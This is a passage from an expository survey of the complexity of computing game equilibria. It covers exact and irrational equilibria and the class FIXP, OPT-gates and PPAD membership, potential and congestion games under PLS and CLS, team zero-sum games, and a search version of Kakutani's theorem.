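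Rubinstein's assumption is weaker, requiring only a lower bound of 2^(n/(log n)^c) steps for some constant c, which may be large. Even with c = 1, the exponent n/log n is far below that of the new algorithm. For instance, if log₂ n = 2⁴⁰ and the hidden constant is 1, the new algorithm divides the exponent by about 655, but it would have to divide it by more than 10¹² to contradict the assumption with c = 1. The new algorithm therefore does not contradict Rubinstein's assumption, as Deng and colleagues also concluded. The lower bound for games does not change either, because the o(1) in n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) already covers losses of this size.

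One theorem in Golowich's paper did lose its hypothesis, the original Exponential Time Hypothesis. The theorem gives a lower bound for "free games", in which a referee sends independent questions to two cooperating players and the task is to estimate their best chance of winning. The proof only requires excluding running times of the form 2^(m^(1−η)) for a constant η > 0, where m is the size of an intermediate problem, so a hypothesis that allows for logarithmic savings should be enough to restore the theorem.

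A SAT algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would also refute Rubinstein's assumption. The present algorithms are much slower than that, and they do not speed up any computation that people could run. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

Some evidence that two-player games are hard does not depend on any such hypothesis. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* considers algorithms that combine a sum-of-squares relaxation with a list of candidate solutions, which include the best algorithms for exact and approximate equilibria. It proves that every such algorithm needs either a relaxation of exponential size or a list of n^(Ω(log n)) candidates. The length of this list matches the number of candidates in the search of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, up to a constant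 factor in the exponent. Another result is that, for some constant ε, players who each know only their own n × n payoff table must exchange n^(2−o(1)) bits to find an ε-approximate equilibrium, almost as many as it takes to send a whole table.

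## Exact equilibria and irrational numbers, 2007-2024

The Lemke-Howson algorithm can write down an exact equilibrium of a bimatrix game because one always exists in rational numbers. Concave games offer no such guarantee, even with two players. Suppose that each player chooses a number in [0, 1] and that the payoffs are

−(x₁ − (1 − x₂²))² and −(x₂ − x₁)².

Each payoff is a downward parabola in the player's own choice. Player 1's best response is 1 − x₂², and player 2's is x₁. In equilibrium, both therefore choose the same x, with x = 1 − x². The only solution in [0, 1] is the irrational number (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618.

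Irrational solutions can arise here because the slope of player 1's payoff, 2(1 − x₂² − x₁), contains a square. Products of probabilities can also produce them in three-player finite games. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) cites a theorem by Bubelis that any real root of any polynomial in one variable can appear, up to scaling, as a probability in an equilibrium of some three-player game.

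An irrational equilibrium can be easy to approximate. Since x² + x − 1 is negative at 0 and positive at 1, halving the interval 50 times gives the root between them to about 15 digits. The golden-ratio game satisfies Rosen's uniqueness condition with equal weights, so the polynomial-time methods for monotone games also apply to it. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* mentions a practical case, first-price auctions in which bidders with limited budgets skip some auctions at random. The equilibrium is unique and may be irrational, but an algorithm can approximate it in polynomial time.

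### Circuits over the real numbers

Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP in 2007 to classify exact fixed-point problems. They describe the map by an algebraic circuit that starts from input variables and rational constants. Each gate adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, or takes their maximum or minimum. A basic FIXP problem consists of a polytope, described by linear inequalities with rational coefficients, and a circuit that maps this polytope into itself without ever dividing by zero. The solutions are the fixed points of the map. For the golden-ratio game, a circuit with one multiplication and one subtraction computes the map 1 − x² on [0, 1].

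FIXP contains every problem that reduces to one of these basic problems in such a way that each coordinate of the solution has the form ay + b. Here y is a single coordinate of the fixed point, and a and b are rational numbers that an algorithm can compute quickly from the input. This restriction keeps hard computation with real numbers out of the last step of the reduction, and it ensures that a good approximation of the fixed point gives a good approximation of the solution. The circuit is only a finite description of the map, like the formula 1 − x², so no computer has to run it on irrational numbers.

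Nash's map of 1951 uses only arithmetic and maxima, so finding an exact equilibrium of a finite game is in FIXP. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that the problem is FIXP-complete for three or more players. As in the PPAD-completeness proofs, they feed a circuit's outputs back into its inputs and turn each gate into a small game. However, their gates must be exact, and some multiply two variables. The payoffs can express these products when a player's payoff depends on two opponents at once.

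Repeated squaring can produce numbers of size 2^(2^d) in about d steps, far too large for a probability. The proof therefore scales all the values down by a tiny number, which the circuit obtains by repeatedly squaring 1/2. The proof builds a ten-player game, then uses a construction by Bubelis to convert it into a three-player game.

The completeness theorem also shows that addition, multiplication, maxima and rational constants suffice for all of FIXP, without division. Nash's map uses division, but another map with the same fixed points does not. It adds the expected payoff of each action to that action's probability, subtracts a common amount t from all of the player's entries, and replaces negative results with zero, with t chosen so that the entries sum to 1. In the stag hunt, if both hunters choose the stag with probability 1/2, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 4 and hunting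 the hare has 1. The entries are 4.5 and 1.5, so t is 3.5 and the new strategy is always to hunt the stag. At a fixed point, every action in use earns exactly t and no other action earns more, so the fixed point is an equilibrium. A circuit can find t by sorting the entries with maximum and minimum gates.

### Nearly in equilibrium or near an equilibrium

A program that outputs rational numbers can approximate an irrational fixed point in two senses. A *weak* ε-approximation is a point that the map moves by less than ε. A *strong* ε-approximation is a point within ε of a fixed point. For Nash's map, weak approximation is equivalent to finding an ε-approximate equilibrium, up to a polynomial change in ε.

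In the golden-ratio game, as in the two-firm game, a player at distance d from the best response can gain d² by switching to it. If neither player can gain more than ε, both choices are therefore within 2.3√ε of the equilibrium. Two extra binary digits in ε are enough for one more correct binary digit in the answer.

An approximate equilibrium can also be very far from any exact one. In one concave game, 12 players each choose a number in [0, 1]. Player 0 has the payoff −(x₀ − 1/2)². Players 1 to 10 have the payoffs −(xₖ − xₖ₋₁²)², so each wants to match the square of the previous player's choice. The last player chooses y and receives x₁₀y. In the only equilibrium, the choices are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and so on down to x₁₀ = 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, and y = 1 because x₁₀ is positive. If the last player chooses y = 0 instead, that player loses only 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸. The result is an excellent approximate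 equilibrium, but its last coordinate is off by 1, the largest error possible in [0, 1].

Each additional squaring player doubles the number of bits needed to write a small enough ε. With 50 such players, ε would need more than 10¹⁵ bits. Etessami and Yannakakis used repeated squaring to build four-player finite games that have a unique equilibrium and an ε-approximate equilibrium at distance 1 from it, even though ε is doubly exponentially small in a power of the size of the game.

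This cannot happen in bimatrix games. For every distance δ, there is an ε with polynomially many bits such that every ε-approximate equilibrium is within δ of an exact one. Etessami and Yannakakis prove this by starting from an ε-approximate equilibrium and writing the exact equilibrium conditions as linear constraints, relaxed by a common slack. A linear program then minimises the slack over points close to the starting point. The minimum is a fraction with polynomially many bits, so it is either zero or not extremely small. The starting point bounds it above by √ε, so for small enough ε it must be zero, and the program's solution is an exact equilibrium near the starting point.

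### Sums of square roots

Weak approximation is in PPAD for Nash's map. Strong approximation of FIXP problems forms its own class, FIXPₐ, which Etessami and Yannakakis related to the old sum-of-square-roots problem. That problem is to decide, given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k, whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k. It arises whenever a program compares the length of a route between grid points with a limit.

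A calculator can determine whether a short sum of square roots exceeds an integer. For example, √5 + √6 + √11 is about 8.002, so it exceeds 8. For long sums, the difference might be so small that detecting it requires exponentially many digits, and nobody had ruled this out when Etessami and Yannakakis wrote. The problem is solvable in PSPACE, meaning with polynomial memory, but whether it is even in NP had been open since the 1970s.

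Their reduction builds a game in which two actions have equilibrium probabilities proportional to the sum of square roots and to k. Another player is rewarded for matching the more likely of these actions and so, like the last player in the 12-player game, turns a tiny difference in probability into a large one. The resulting three-player game has a unique equilibrium, in which one action has probability either 0 or almost 1, depending on the answer to the sum-of-square-roots problem. Estimating this probability with any constant error below 1/2 therefore solves the problem.

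The same holds for PosSLP, a problem that seems even harder. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a circuit that starts from 0 and 1 and adds, subtracts and multiplies produces a positive number, which may be too long to write down. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would let ordinary computers efficiently simulate machines that do each exact rational arithmetic operation in one step, however long the numbers. Both problems reduce to equilibrium approximation even when the game has a unique equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. In a bimatrix game, by contrast, knowing which actions have positive probability would make the equilibrium easy to compute.

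Strong approximation is also in PSPACE. The proof uses a variable for every gate and describes the gate by polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, c is the maximum of a and b exactly when c ≥ a, c ≥ b and (c − a)(c − b) = 0. Known algorithms decide in PSPACE whether such a system has a real solution, and binary search then finds the coordinates one at a time. *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020) suggests that FIXP is probably close to the harder end of the range between P and PSPACE, whereas PPAD lies within the search versions of NP ∩ coNP. No one has proved that strong approximation is strictly harder than weak approximation, and such a proof would imply P ≠ PSPACE, which is itself an open problem.

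*On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) proves FIXPₐ-completeness for auctions in which the unknowns are the bidders' bid multipliers or their probabilities of taking part.

### A gate that optimises

The usual existence proof for concave games replaces each player's choice with a best response. It was not clear how to put this step into a FIXP circuit, because such circuits compute only continuous functions and best responses can jump. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues solved this in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) with a component called the OPT-gate, which has to give the right answer only when the input to the whole circuit is a fixed point.

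Matching pennies shows why this weaker requirement helps. If the mismatcher plays heads with probability y, the slope of the matcher's payoff is 2(2y − 1). Instead of computing a best response, let the circuit take the matcher's current probability x and return

min(1, max(0, x + 2(2y − 1))).

This formula is continuous. For a given y, the values of x that it leaves unchanged are exactly the matcher's best responses, which are x = 1 if y > 1/2, x = 0 if y < 1/2, and every x if y = 1/2. Replacing the slope with any other number s gives a "step gate", whose value at a fixed point is 1 if s > 0, 0 if s < 0, and any number from 0 to 1 if s = 0.

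The OPT-gate uses step gates to handle constraints. Suppose the task is to minimise a convex function f(x) subject to convex constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, with every coordinate of x between −R and R. The circuit takes a candidate x as an extra input and does the following:

1. For each constraint, a step gate computes μᵢ from gᵢ(x). At a fixed point, μᵢ is 1 if x violates the constraint, 0 if the constraint holds with room to spare, and between 0 and 1 if it holds with equality.
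2. The circuit sets μ₀ = 1 − max(μ₁, …, μₖ).
3. It moves x to x − μ₀v₀ − Σᵢ μᵢvᵢ, where v₀ is a gradient of f and vᵢ is a gradient of gᵢ, and cuts off each coordinate at −R and R. At kinks, it uses subgradients, the slopes of supporting lines or planes.

For example, to maximise x on [−1, 1] subject to x ≤ 1/2, let f(x) = −x and g₁(x) = x − 1/2. The step then takes x to x + μ₀ − μ₁. Above 1/2, μ₁ is 1 and μ₀ is 0, so x moves down. Below 1/2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₀ is 1, so x moves up. At 1/2, x stays still if μ₀ = μ₁ = 1/2, and this is the only fixed point.

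In general, a point that violates a constraint has μ₀ = 0, so f does not affect the step. By convexity, the remaining terms push x towards every permitted point, so x cannot be fixed. At a permitted fixed point with μ₀ > 0, the gradient of f balances the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality and any push against the sides of the box. For a convex problem, this proves that x is optimal.

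Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues ensure that μ₀ is positive by assuming a version of Slater's condition, in which some point satisfies every inequality strictly, including the bounds −R and R. The gate also accepts linear equations as constraints, provided they are linearly independent. Some such assumption is necessary. For example, suppose we maximise x₂ subject to x₁ + ax₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0, with both variables between −1 and 1. The maximum is at (0, 0) for every a > 0, but at (0, 1) when a = 0. A continuous circuit whose fixed points give (0, 0) for every a > 0 must also have a fixed point that gives (0, 0) when a = 0, where the correct answer is (0, 1).

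For a concave game, the circuit contains one OPT-gate per player, which maximises that player's payoff against the others' current choices. Every fixed point of the circuit is an equilibrium, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP. The result requires circuits for the constraints and for the gradients of the payoffs and constraints, and choice sets that satisfy Slater's condition. Since concave games include three-player finite games, the problem is FIXP-complete.

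Finding exact equilibria is hard even with two players if circuits describe the payoffs. In the golden-ratio game, replace 1 − x₂² with F(x₂), where F is any FIXP circuit that maps a cube into itself, and let both players choose points in that cube. With payoffs −‖x₁ − F(x₂)‖² and −‖x₂ − x₁‖², the equilibria are exactly the pairs (x, x) with F(x) = x. Limiting the number of players to two therefore does not make exact equilibria easier to find in concave games, although it does in finite games.

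### When exact equilibria are rational

For a game with rational equilibria, membership in FIXP is a weak result, because an algorithm might be able to output an exact solution. PPAD is the natural class for such games. Etessami and Yannakakis had shown that PPAD is FIXP restricted to circuits that can multiply variables by constants but not by each other. Such a circuit computes a piecewise-linear map, and within each piece a fixed point solves linear equations with rational coefficients, so a rational solution exists. For example, max(0, 1 − 2x) has the fixed point 1/3. Conversely, the Brouwer maps used to prove PPAD-completeness can be made piecewise linear by interpolating between grid points.

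This theorem suggested a way to prove that exact problems are in PPAD, but the OPT-gate did not fit into a piecewise-linear circuit, because the term μ₀v₀ multiplies two variables. Theorists instead designed a separate pivoting algorithm, similar to Lemke-Howson, for each problem, or rounded approximate solutions to exact ones. In *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023; STOC 2024), Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues replaced these arguments with a linear-OPT-gate. The gate handles linear constraints with fixed coefficients on the left-hand side, and objectives, such as linear and convex quadratic functions, whose gradients a piecewise-linear circuit can compute.

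The linear-OPT-gate replaces μ₀ with a small constant ε. The objective now still pushes x when x violates a constraint, so ε must be small enough for the constraint's push to outweigh the objective's. Suppose the constraint x ≤ 1/2 in the earlier example is written as x/100 ≤ 1/200, so that its gradient is only 1/100. With ε = 1/10, the objective pushes x up harder than the constraint pushes it down, and x = 1 becomes a fixed point even though it violates the constraint. With any ε below 1/100, the only fixed point is 1/2. The main technical step is to show that an algorithm can always compute a small enough ε from the fixed parts of the gate, without knowing the gate's inputs. Because the coefficients are fixed, the linear-OPT-gate doesn't need Slater's condition.

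The resulting theorem shows that finding an exact equilibrium of a "PL concave game" is in PPAD. In these games, the choice sets are polytopes and a piecewise-linear circuit can compute the slope of each player's payoff, so the payoffs themselves may be quadratic. The two-firm game qualifies because firm 1's slope, 12 − 2x₁ − x₂, is linear. All bimatrix and polymatrix games also qualify, because their slopes are linear in the opponents' probabilities. The problem is PPAD-complete because it is already PPAD-hard for bimatrix games.

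The class also includes traffic games in which each player divides a load among several routes and the delay on each road is a piecewise-linear function of the total load on that road. Klimm and Warode proved PPAD-membership for linear delays in 2020 with a new pivoting algorithm. With the linear-OPT-gate, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues only have to write down each player's cost minimisation problem, and their proof also covers piecewise-linear delays.

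The golden-ratio game falls outside this class because its slope contains x₂². Three-player finite games generally fall outside it too, because their slopes contain products of probabilities. Some games outside the class still have rational equilibria. For example, replacing the 1 in the golden-ratio game with 3/4 leaves x₂² in the slope, but the only equilibrium is then (1/2, 1/2). For concave games in general, membership in PPAD holds only for approximate equilibria, as Papadimitriou and colleagues proved in 2022.

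## Potential games and local search, 1996-2021

In some games, equilibria exist for a simpler reason than a fixed point theorem. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied these potential games in 1996. A function Φ of the joint choice is an exact potential if

uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = Φ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Φ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

for every player i, any two choices xᵢ and yᵢ, and all choices x₋ᵢ of the others. Whatever a player gains or loses by deviating alone, Φ rises or falls by the same amount.

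The stag hunt has a potential Φ that equals 7 when both hunters choose the stag, 1 when both choose the hare, and 0 when they choose differently. If both have chosen the stag and one switches to the hare, that hunter's payoff falls from 8 to 1, and Φ also falls by 7.

If the players of a finite potential game take turns switching to any action that raises their own payoff, each switch raises the potential Φ, so no combination of actions can occur twice. There are finitely many combinations, so the switching must end, and it can end only at a pure equilibrium, where nobody randomises and nobody gains by switching. Matching pennies has no potential, because one of the two players can always gain by switching.

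### Congestion games

Robert Rosenthal had described the best-known potential games in 1973. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route. The delay dᵣ(k) on road r depends only on the number k of players who use it, and each player wants to minimise their total delay. If nᵣ players use road r, Rosenthal's potential is

Σᵣ (dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(nᵣ)).

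A driver who leaves a road r with k users removes dᵣ(k), the driver's old delay there, from the potential. Joining a road r with k users adds dᵣ(k + 1), the driver's new delay. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's own cost.

For example, let three drivers choose between road A, which takes 10 minutes for each driver on it, and road B, which always takes 25. If all three use A, each needs 30 minutes and the potential is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. If one driver moves to B, that driver saves 5 minutes and the potential falls to 10 + 20 + 25 = 55. The other two now need 20 minutes each, so they stay on A.

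When delays are whole numbers, every improving move lowers the potential by at least 1, so play ends quickly if the delays are small. But a delay with 100 binary digits can be about 10³⁰, and in some games the players can keep improving for exponentially many moves.

### PLS and pure equilibria

David Johnson, Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class PLS, for "polynomial local search", in 1988. Its model problem takes two circuits, S and V, as input. Given a string v of n bits, S outputs another string S(v), and V outputs a value V(v). The task is to find a v that S does not improve, meaning that V(S(v)) ≥ V(v). Such a v exists because a search that follows S while the value falls must eventually stop. PLS contains the total search problems that reduce to this one.

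Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game belongs to PLS because the function S can make an improving move if there is one, and the function V can compute Rosenthal's potential. In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) proved that the problem is PLS-complete and found a polynomial-time algorithm for road networks in which all drivers have the same start and destination.

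To see why that case is easy, suppose that delays never fall as traffic grows, and replace each road with n lanes that hold one driver each and have delays dᵣ(1), …, dᵣ(n). The routing of n drivers with the smallest total lane delay fills each road's fastest lanes first, so that total equals Rosenthal's potential. Standard network flow algorithms find the minimum.

Skopalik and Vöcking showed in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that finding even an approximate equilibrium is in general PLS-complete. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor of α by switching strategies, and the result holds for every fixed α > 1.

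A mixed equilibrium might still be easier to find, since every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium but not vice versa. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is in PPAD because of Nash's map and in PLS because of the potential. Theorists believe neither class contains the other, in which case a problem in both cannot be complete for either.

### Potentials of concave games

In a concave game with a potential Φ, each player's payoff differs from Φ only by a term that does not depend on that player's choice, so Φ is concave in each player's choice. Whether an equilibrium is easy to find depends on whether Φ is also concave in all the choices jointly.

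The two-firm game has the potential

Φ(x₁, x₂) = 12x₁ + 12x₂ − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂.

The Hessian of Φ, its matrix of second derivatives, has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) and eigenvalues −1 and −3, so Φ is jointly concave. Its maximum is 48, at the equilibrium (4, 4). Both firms earn more at (3, 3) than at the equilibrium, but Φ is only 45 there, so Φ does not measure the firms' profits.

If a game has a jointly concave potential Φ and the players have separate choice sets, every equilibrium x maximises Φ. An equilibrium satisfies the variational inequality ∇Φ(x)·(y − x) ≤ 0 for every joint choice y, so joint concavity gives Φ(y) ≤ Φ(x). Convex optimisation finds the maximum to accuracy ε in time polynomial in log(1/ε). These games are also monotone, so the cutting-plane methods for monotone games apply.

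Now suppose that two players choose numbers in [0, 1] and both receive

3x₁x₂ − x₁² − x₂².

This common payoff is itself a potential function for the game. It is concave in x₁ and in x₂ separately, but not jointly, because its Hessian, with rows (−2, 3) and (3, −2), has eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, 1). Each player's best response is 1.5 times the other's choice, capped at 1, so the equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1). At (0, 0) the payoff is 0. The players could raise it by both increasing their choices by any equal amount, but neither can raise it alone.

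Because Φ is concave in each player's own choice, the equilibria of such a game are exactly the stationary points of Φ, also known as KKT points after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. At a stationary point of a function on a cube, the partial derivative is zero in every coordinate that lies strictly between its bounds, at most zero in every coordinate at its lower bound, and at least zero in every coordinate at its upper bound. An equilibrium need not be a local maximum of Φ.

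Finite potential games with randomisation also usually belong here. In the stag hunt, the expected potential is 8pq − p − q + 1. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 8 and −8, so the mixed equilibrium (1/8, 1/8) is a saddle point.

### Why only high accuracy is hard

A potential makes stationary points easy to find at moderate accuracy. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of ∇Φ. Each step of gradient ascent goes from x to x′, the permitted point nearest to x + ∇Φ(x)/L. The first-order gain in Φ is at least L‖x′ − x‖², and the second-order term can reduce it by at most half, so Φ rises by at least (L/2)‖x′ − x‖². If Φ lies between 0 and 1, at most 2/(Lδ²) steps can have length δ or more before a shorter one occurs. When a step is short, no player can gain much by deviating.

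Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² steps if the other parameters are fixed. This is polynomial when 1/ε is polynomial in the input size. General concave games are PPAD-hard at that accuracy, since they include bimatrix games. Unlike potential games, they need not have a single function that increases whenever a player improves their own payoff.

For ε = 2⁻⁵⁰, however, the bound for gradient ascent is about 10³⁰ steps. The problem is still easy for a function of one variable, because an algorithm can repeatedly halve an interval in which the slope changes from positive to negative. No such shortcut exists in general for functions of two variables, by a theorem from 2020.

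### Gradient descent and CLS

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS, for "continuous local search", in 2011 to describe problems that lie in both PPAD and PLS. The input to its model problem is two Lipschitz functions on a cube: g, which maps each point x to a point g(x) in the cube, and p, which assigns a value to each point. The task is to find an x where moving to g(x) lowers the value by at most ε, that is, p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε. They conjectured that CLS is smaller than the intersection PPAD ∩ PLS.

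The only known complete problems for the intersection were artificial. In one of them, the input is an End-of-a-Line graph and an unrelated instance of a PLS problem, and the task is to solve either one. Any problem in both classes reduces to this one, because one can translate its input into both forms and convert a solution of either into a solution of the original.

In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020), Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues refuted the conjecture by proving that finding an approximate stationary point of a smooth function on the unit square is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. Gradient descent is a form of continuous local search, so this problem is also in CLS, and CLS therefore equals PPAD ∩ PLS.

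Their proof combines an End-of-a-Line graph with a PLS-complete problem called Iter. In Iter, the numbers 1 to 2ⁿ stand in a row, and a circuit C maps each number to itself or to a larger one, with C(1) > 1. The task is to find a number that C moves to a number that stays where it is. From these two inputs the proof builds a function f to be minimised:

1. Divide the square into a grid with 2ⁿ squares per side and assign the graph's vertices to the squares on the diagonal, in the order of their binary numbers.
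2. Draw each arrow of the graph as a narrow path between two of these squares. Let f fall along a path to a larger number and rise along a path to a smaller one. Everywhere else, f slopes down towards the corner where the known end lies.
3. The ends of lines now produce stationary points, as intended. So does every vertex where a line turns from larger to smaller numbers or back.
4. At each of these turns, insert a maze that encodes Iter. Every number that C moves has a path in the maze. If C moves u to a number that C also moves, the path of u joins that number's path. Otherwise it comes to a dead end, and only dead ends produce stationary points.

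On the line 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, whose vertices are 0, 5, 3 and 6 in decimal, f falls from vertex 0 to vertex 5, rises from 5 to 3 and falls again from 3 to 6. Without the mazes, both 5 and 3 would be false solutions. Letting f fall along the whole line would be simpler, but its value at a vertex would then depend on the number of steps from the start, which nobody knows how to compute quickly.

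With the mazes in place, every approximate stationary point yields either an end of a line or a solution to Iter. The last part of the proof uses cubic polynomials to extend f smoothly between the grid points. Fearnley and colleagues had to check 101 kinds of small square for unintended stationary points, but symmetry reduced these to four cases. The squares are exponentially narrow, so the theorem needs an exponentially small ε.

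### Mixed equilibria of congestion games

The function f does not have to be convex in each variable, so its stationary points need not be equilibria of a concave game. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) showed that the problem remains PPAD ∩ PLS-complete for potentials that are concave in each coordinate, even for polynomials of degree 5. Finding an equilibrium of a concave game whose potential is not jointly concave is thus CLS-complete at exponentially small ε. The same holds for finding mixed equilibria of congestion games whose input lists every player's options.

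The proof turns a two-variable function φ into a game with a common payoff. In a first version, some players choose a point x, others choose a point y, and all receive

−‖x − y‖² + εφ(x).

The first term makes each player imitate the other, so even players who randomise stay within a small neighbourhood. If the slope of φ there is not close to zero, a player who takes a small enough step uphill gains more from φ than they lose by imitating less closely. Every equilibrium is therefore near a stationary point of φ.

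In a finite game, one player cannot choose a number to exponential precision, so Babichenko and Rubinstein give each binary digit its own player. Moving from 0111 to 1000 then changes the number by one unit but requires four players to switch at once. To solve this, they add a "veto player", who can override the last digits with a pattern such as 0111 or 1000, making the move alone.

Additional players act as the gates of a circuit that computes φ and its slopes. Because all players share one payoff, a player at a gate might miscalculate to help later gates. To prevent this, the weights in the payoff shrink exponentially along the circuit. This leaves only a tiny incentive at the end of the circuit, so the construction uses more players and several shifted copies of x to ensure that this incentive can still move x.

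The resulting payoff is a sum of terms that each involve at most five players, so the game is easy to write as a congestion game. Each combination of five players' actions becomes a resource, and each player uses the resources that match their own action. A resource affects payoffs only when all five players use it.

That construction does not produce a road network, where a player's options are the paths between two places. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved that finding a mixed equilibrium in this case is CLS-complete, even if the delay on every road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. They proved the same for games on a graph in which neighbours play two-player games with a common payoff. When each player has two actions, the potential of such a game is bilinear, meaning quadratic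 with no squared variables.

Earlier hardness proofs for quadratic functions relied on squares. Replacing z² with a product xy of two copies of z can create stationary points where the copies disagree. For example, the only stationary point when minimising z² − z on [0, 1] is 1/2, but minimising xy − (x + y)/2 with x and y in [0, 1] also gives one at x = 0, y = 1. The new proof adds control variables for each pair of copies. If any control lies strictly between 0 and 1 at a stationary point, the copies it governs must agree and give a solution to the original problem. If all controls are 0 or 1, together they give a solution to a version of that problem on a fine grid, from which an algorithm can recover a solution to the original.

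### Teams

The players in a potential game act as a team, with the same goal but separate choices. In a team zero-sum game, two such teams face each other, and each team's common payoff is the negative of the other's. When each team has one player, this is a two-player zero-sum game, which linear programming can solve.

Suppose two teammates each pick one of two doors while an adversary guards one. The team wins 1 if both pick the same unguarded door and 0 otherwise. If all three players choose at random, the team wins with probability 1/4, and this is an equilibrium. The teammates could win half the time if they shared a coin, but in team zero-sum games they must randomize independently. In another equilibrium, which is worse for the team, both teammates always pick the guarded door. They never win, and neither can help by switching alone.

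Finding the team's best equilibrium against a single adversary is NP-hard. For finding any equilibrium, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, proved CLS-completeness. Hardness follows from the theorem on congestion games, since the adversary may have nothing to do. To prove membership, they let the team choose a joint strategy x to minimise its loss U(x, y) and consider the worst case φ(x) = max_y U(x, y). This function has kinks where the adversary's best action changes. Its Moreau envelope,

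min over x′ of φ(x′) + ‖x − x′‖²/(2λ),

is smooth for small enough λ, and it serves as a potential for gradient steps. Once the team is close to a stationary point, a linear program finds a strategy for the adversary that completes an approximate equilibrium. As in potential games, this takes time polynomial in 1/ε.

Finding an equilibrium is easy for two teammates without an active adversary, because the highest entry in their payoff table is an equilibrium. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that adding one active adversary makes the problem CLS-complete. They start from a two-player game with a common payoff where it is CLS-hard to find an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. They then add an adversary who exploits any difference between the teammates' strategies,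 which forces the teammates to use nearly the same one.

Finding a Nash equilibrium with several adversaries is no harder than with one if the adversaries do not affect each other's payoffs. In *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024) proved that this problem is CLS-complete when every payoff is a sum over pairs of players. They also gave a gradient method whose running time grows as 1/ε².

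The argument fails when the adversaries interact, because the linear program may then return a probability distribution over pairs of their actions that two people randomising separately cannot produce. In 2025, Anagnostides, Panageas, Sandholm and Yan proved PPAD-completeness only for a restricted task, in which two teams of three have mirrored roles and must play the same strategies. The same four researchers removed this restriction in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026), which proves that finding any ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two teams of two, even when ε shrinks only as one over a polynomial.

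These games are therefore as hard as general bimatrix games, although their players have only two opposing goals. The proof builds on a reduction by Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni that encodes a Pure-Circuit problem together with a variational inequality, so that every equilibrium solves one of the two. It is still open whether Rubinstein's quasi-polynomial lower bound for constant ε extends to team zero-sum games with a fixed number of players.

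## The general Kakutani problem is PPAD-complete, 2022-2023

Nash's map places finite games in PPAD, but the existence proofs for general concave games use Kakutani's theorem or require exact optimisation. To place concave games in PPAD, Papadimitriou and colleagues first had to restate Kakutani's theorem as a search problem. The input describes a correspondence F, and the task is to find a point x close to the set F(x). They proved in 2022 that this problem is PPAD-complete, so it is exactly as hard as finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point.

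### Why a list of vertices is not enough

Papadimitriou had already defined a problem called Kakutani in 1994. Its input is an algorithm that takes a point x and lists the vertices of F(x). Choosing one vertex at every grid point and interpolating between them turns Kakutani into a Brouwer problem, so Kakutani is in PPAD.

In a concave game, F(x) is a set of best responses, and listing its vertices may be impossible. If 100 indifferent players each choose a number between 0 and 1, F(x) is a cube with 2¹⁰⁰ vertices. If an indifferent player chooses a point in a disc, the list would have to include every point on the disc's boundary. Even a single best response may have irrational coordinates.

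A list of linear inequalities has similar problems. The 100-dimensional cube needs only 200 of them, but the disc needs infinitely many, and the set of points in 100 dimensions with |y₁| + … + |y₁₀₀| ≤ 1 needs 2¹⁰⁰. In *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, Kapron and Samieefar (2024) also reject both formats as too restrictive for games.

One can nevertheless easily test whether a point z belongs to this last set by adding up the absolute values of its coordinates. If the sum exceeds 1, the signs of the coordinates give a hyperplane that separates z from the set. For example, the absolute values of the coordinates of z = (0.9, −0.4) sum to 1.3, and the signs are (1, −1). The expression y₁ − y₂ equals 1.3 at z but is at most 1 on the set. A procedure that performs this test exactly is a strong separation oracle.

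### Weak separation oracles

Strong oracles are not always available. The correspondence that Papadimitriou and colleagues use for games contains all choices whose value is within ε of the maximum. An algorithm can only approximate that maximum, so it cannot locate the boundary of the set exactly.

They therefore describe F by a circuit that may err near the boundary. For a small δ > 0, the inflated set consists of all points within δ of F(x). The deflated set consists of all points that are at least δ deep inside F(x), meaning that the ball of radius δ around them lies in F(x). Given x, z and δ, a weak separation oracle does one of two things:

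- It confirms that z lies in the inflated set.
- It returns a vector a, whose largest entry has absolute value 1, such that a·(y − z) ≤ δ for every y in the deflated set.

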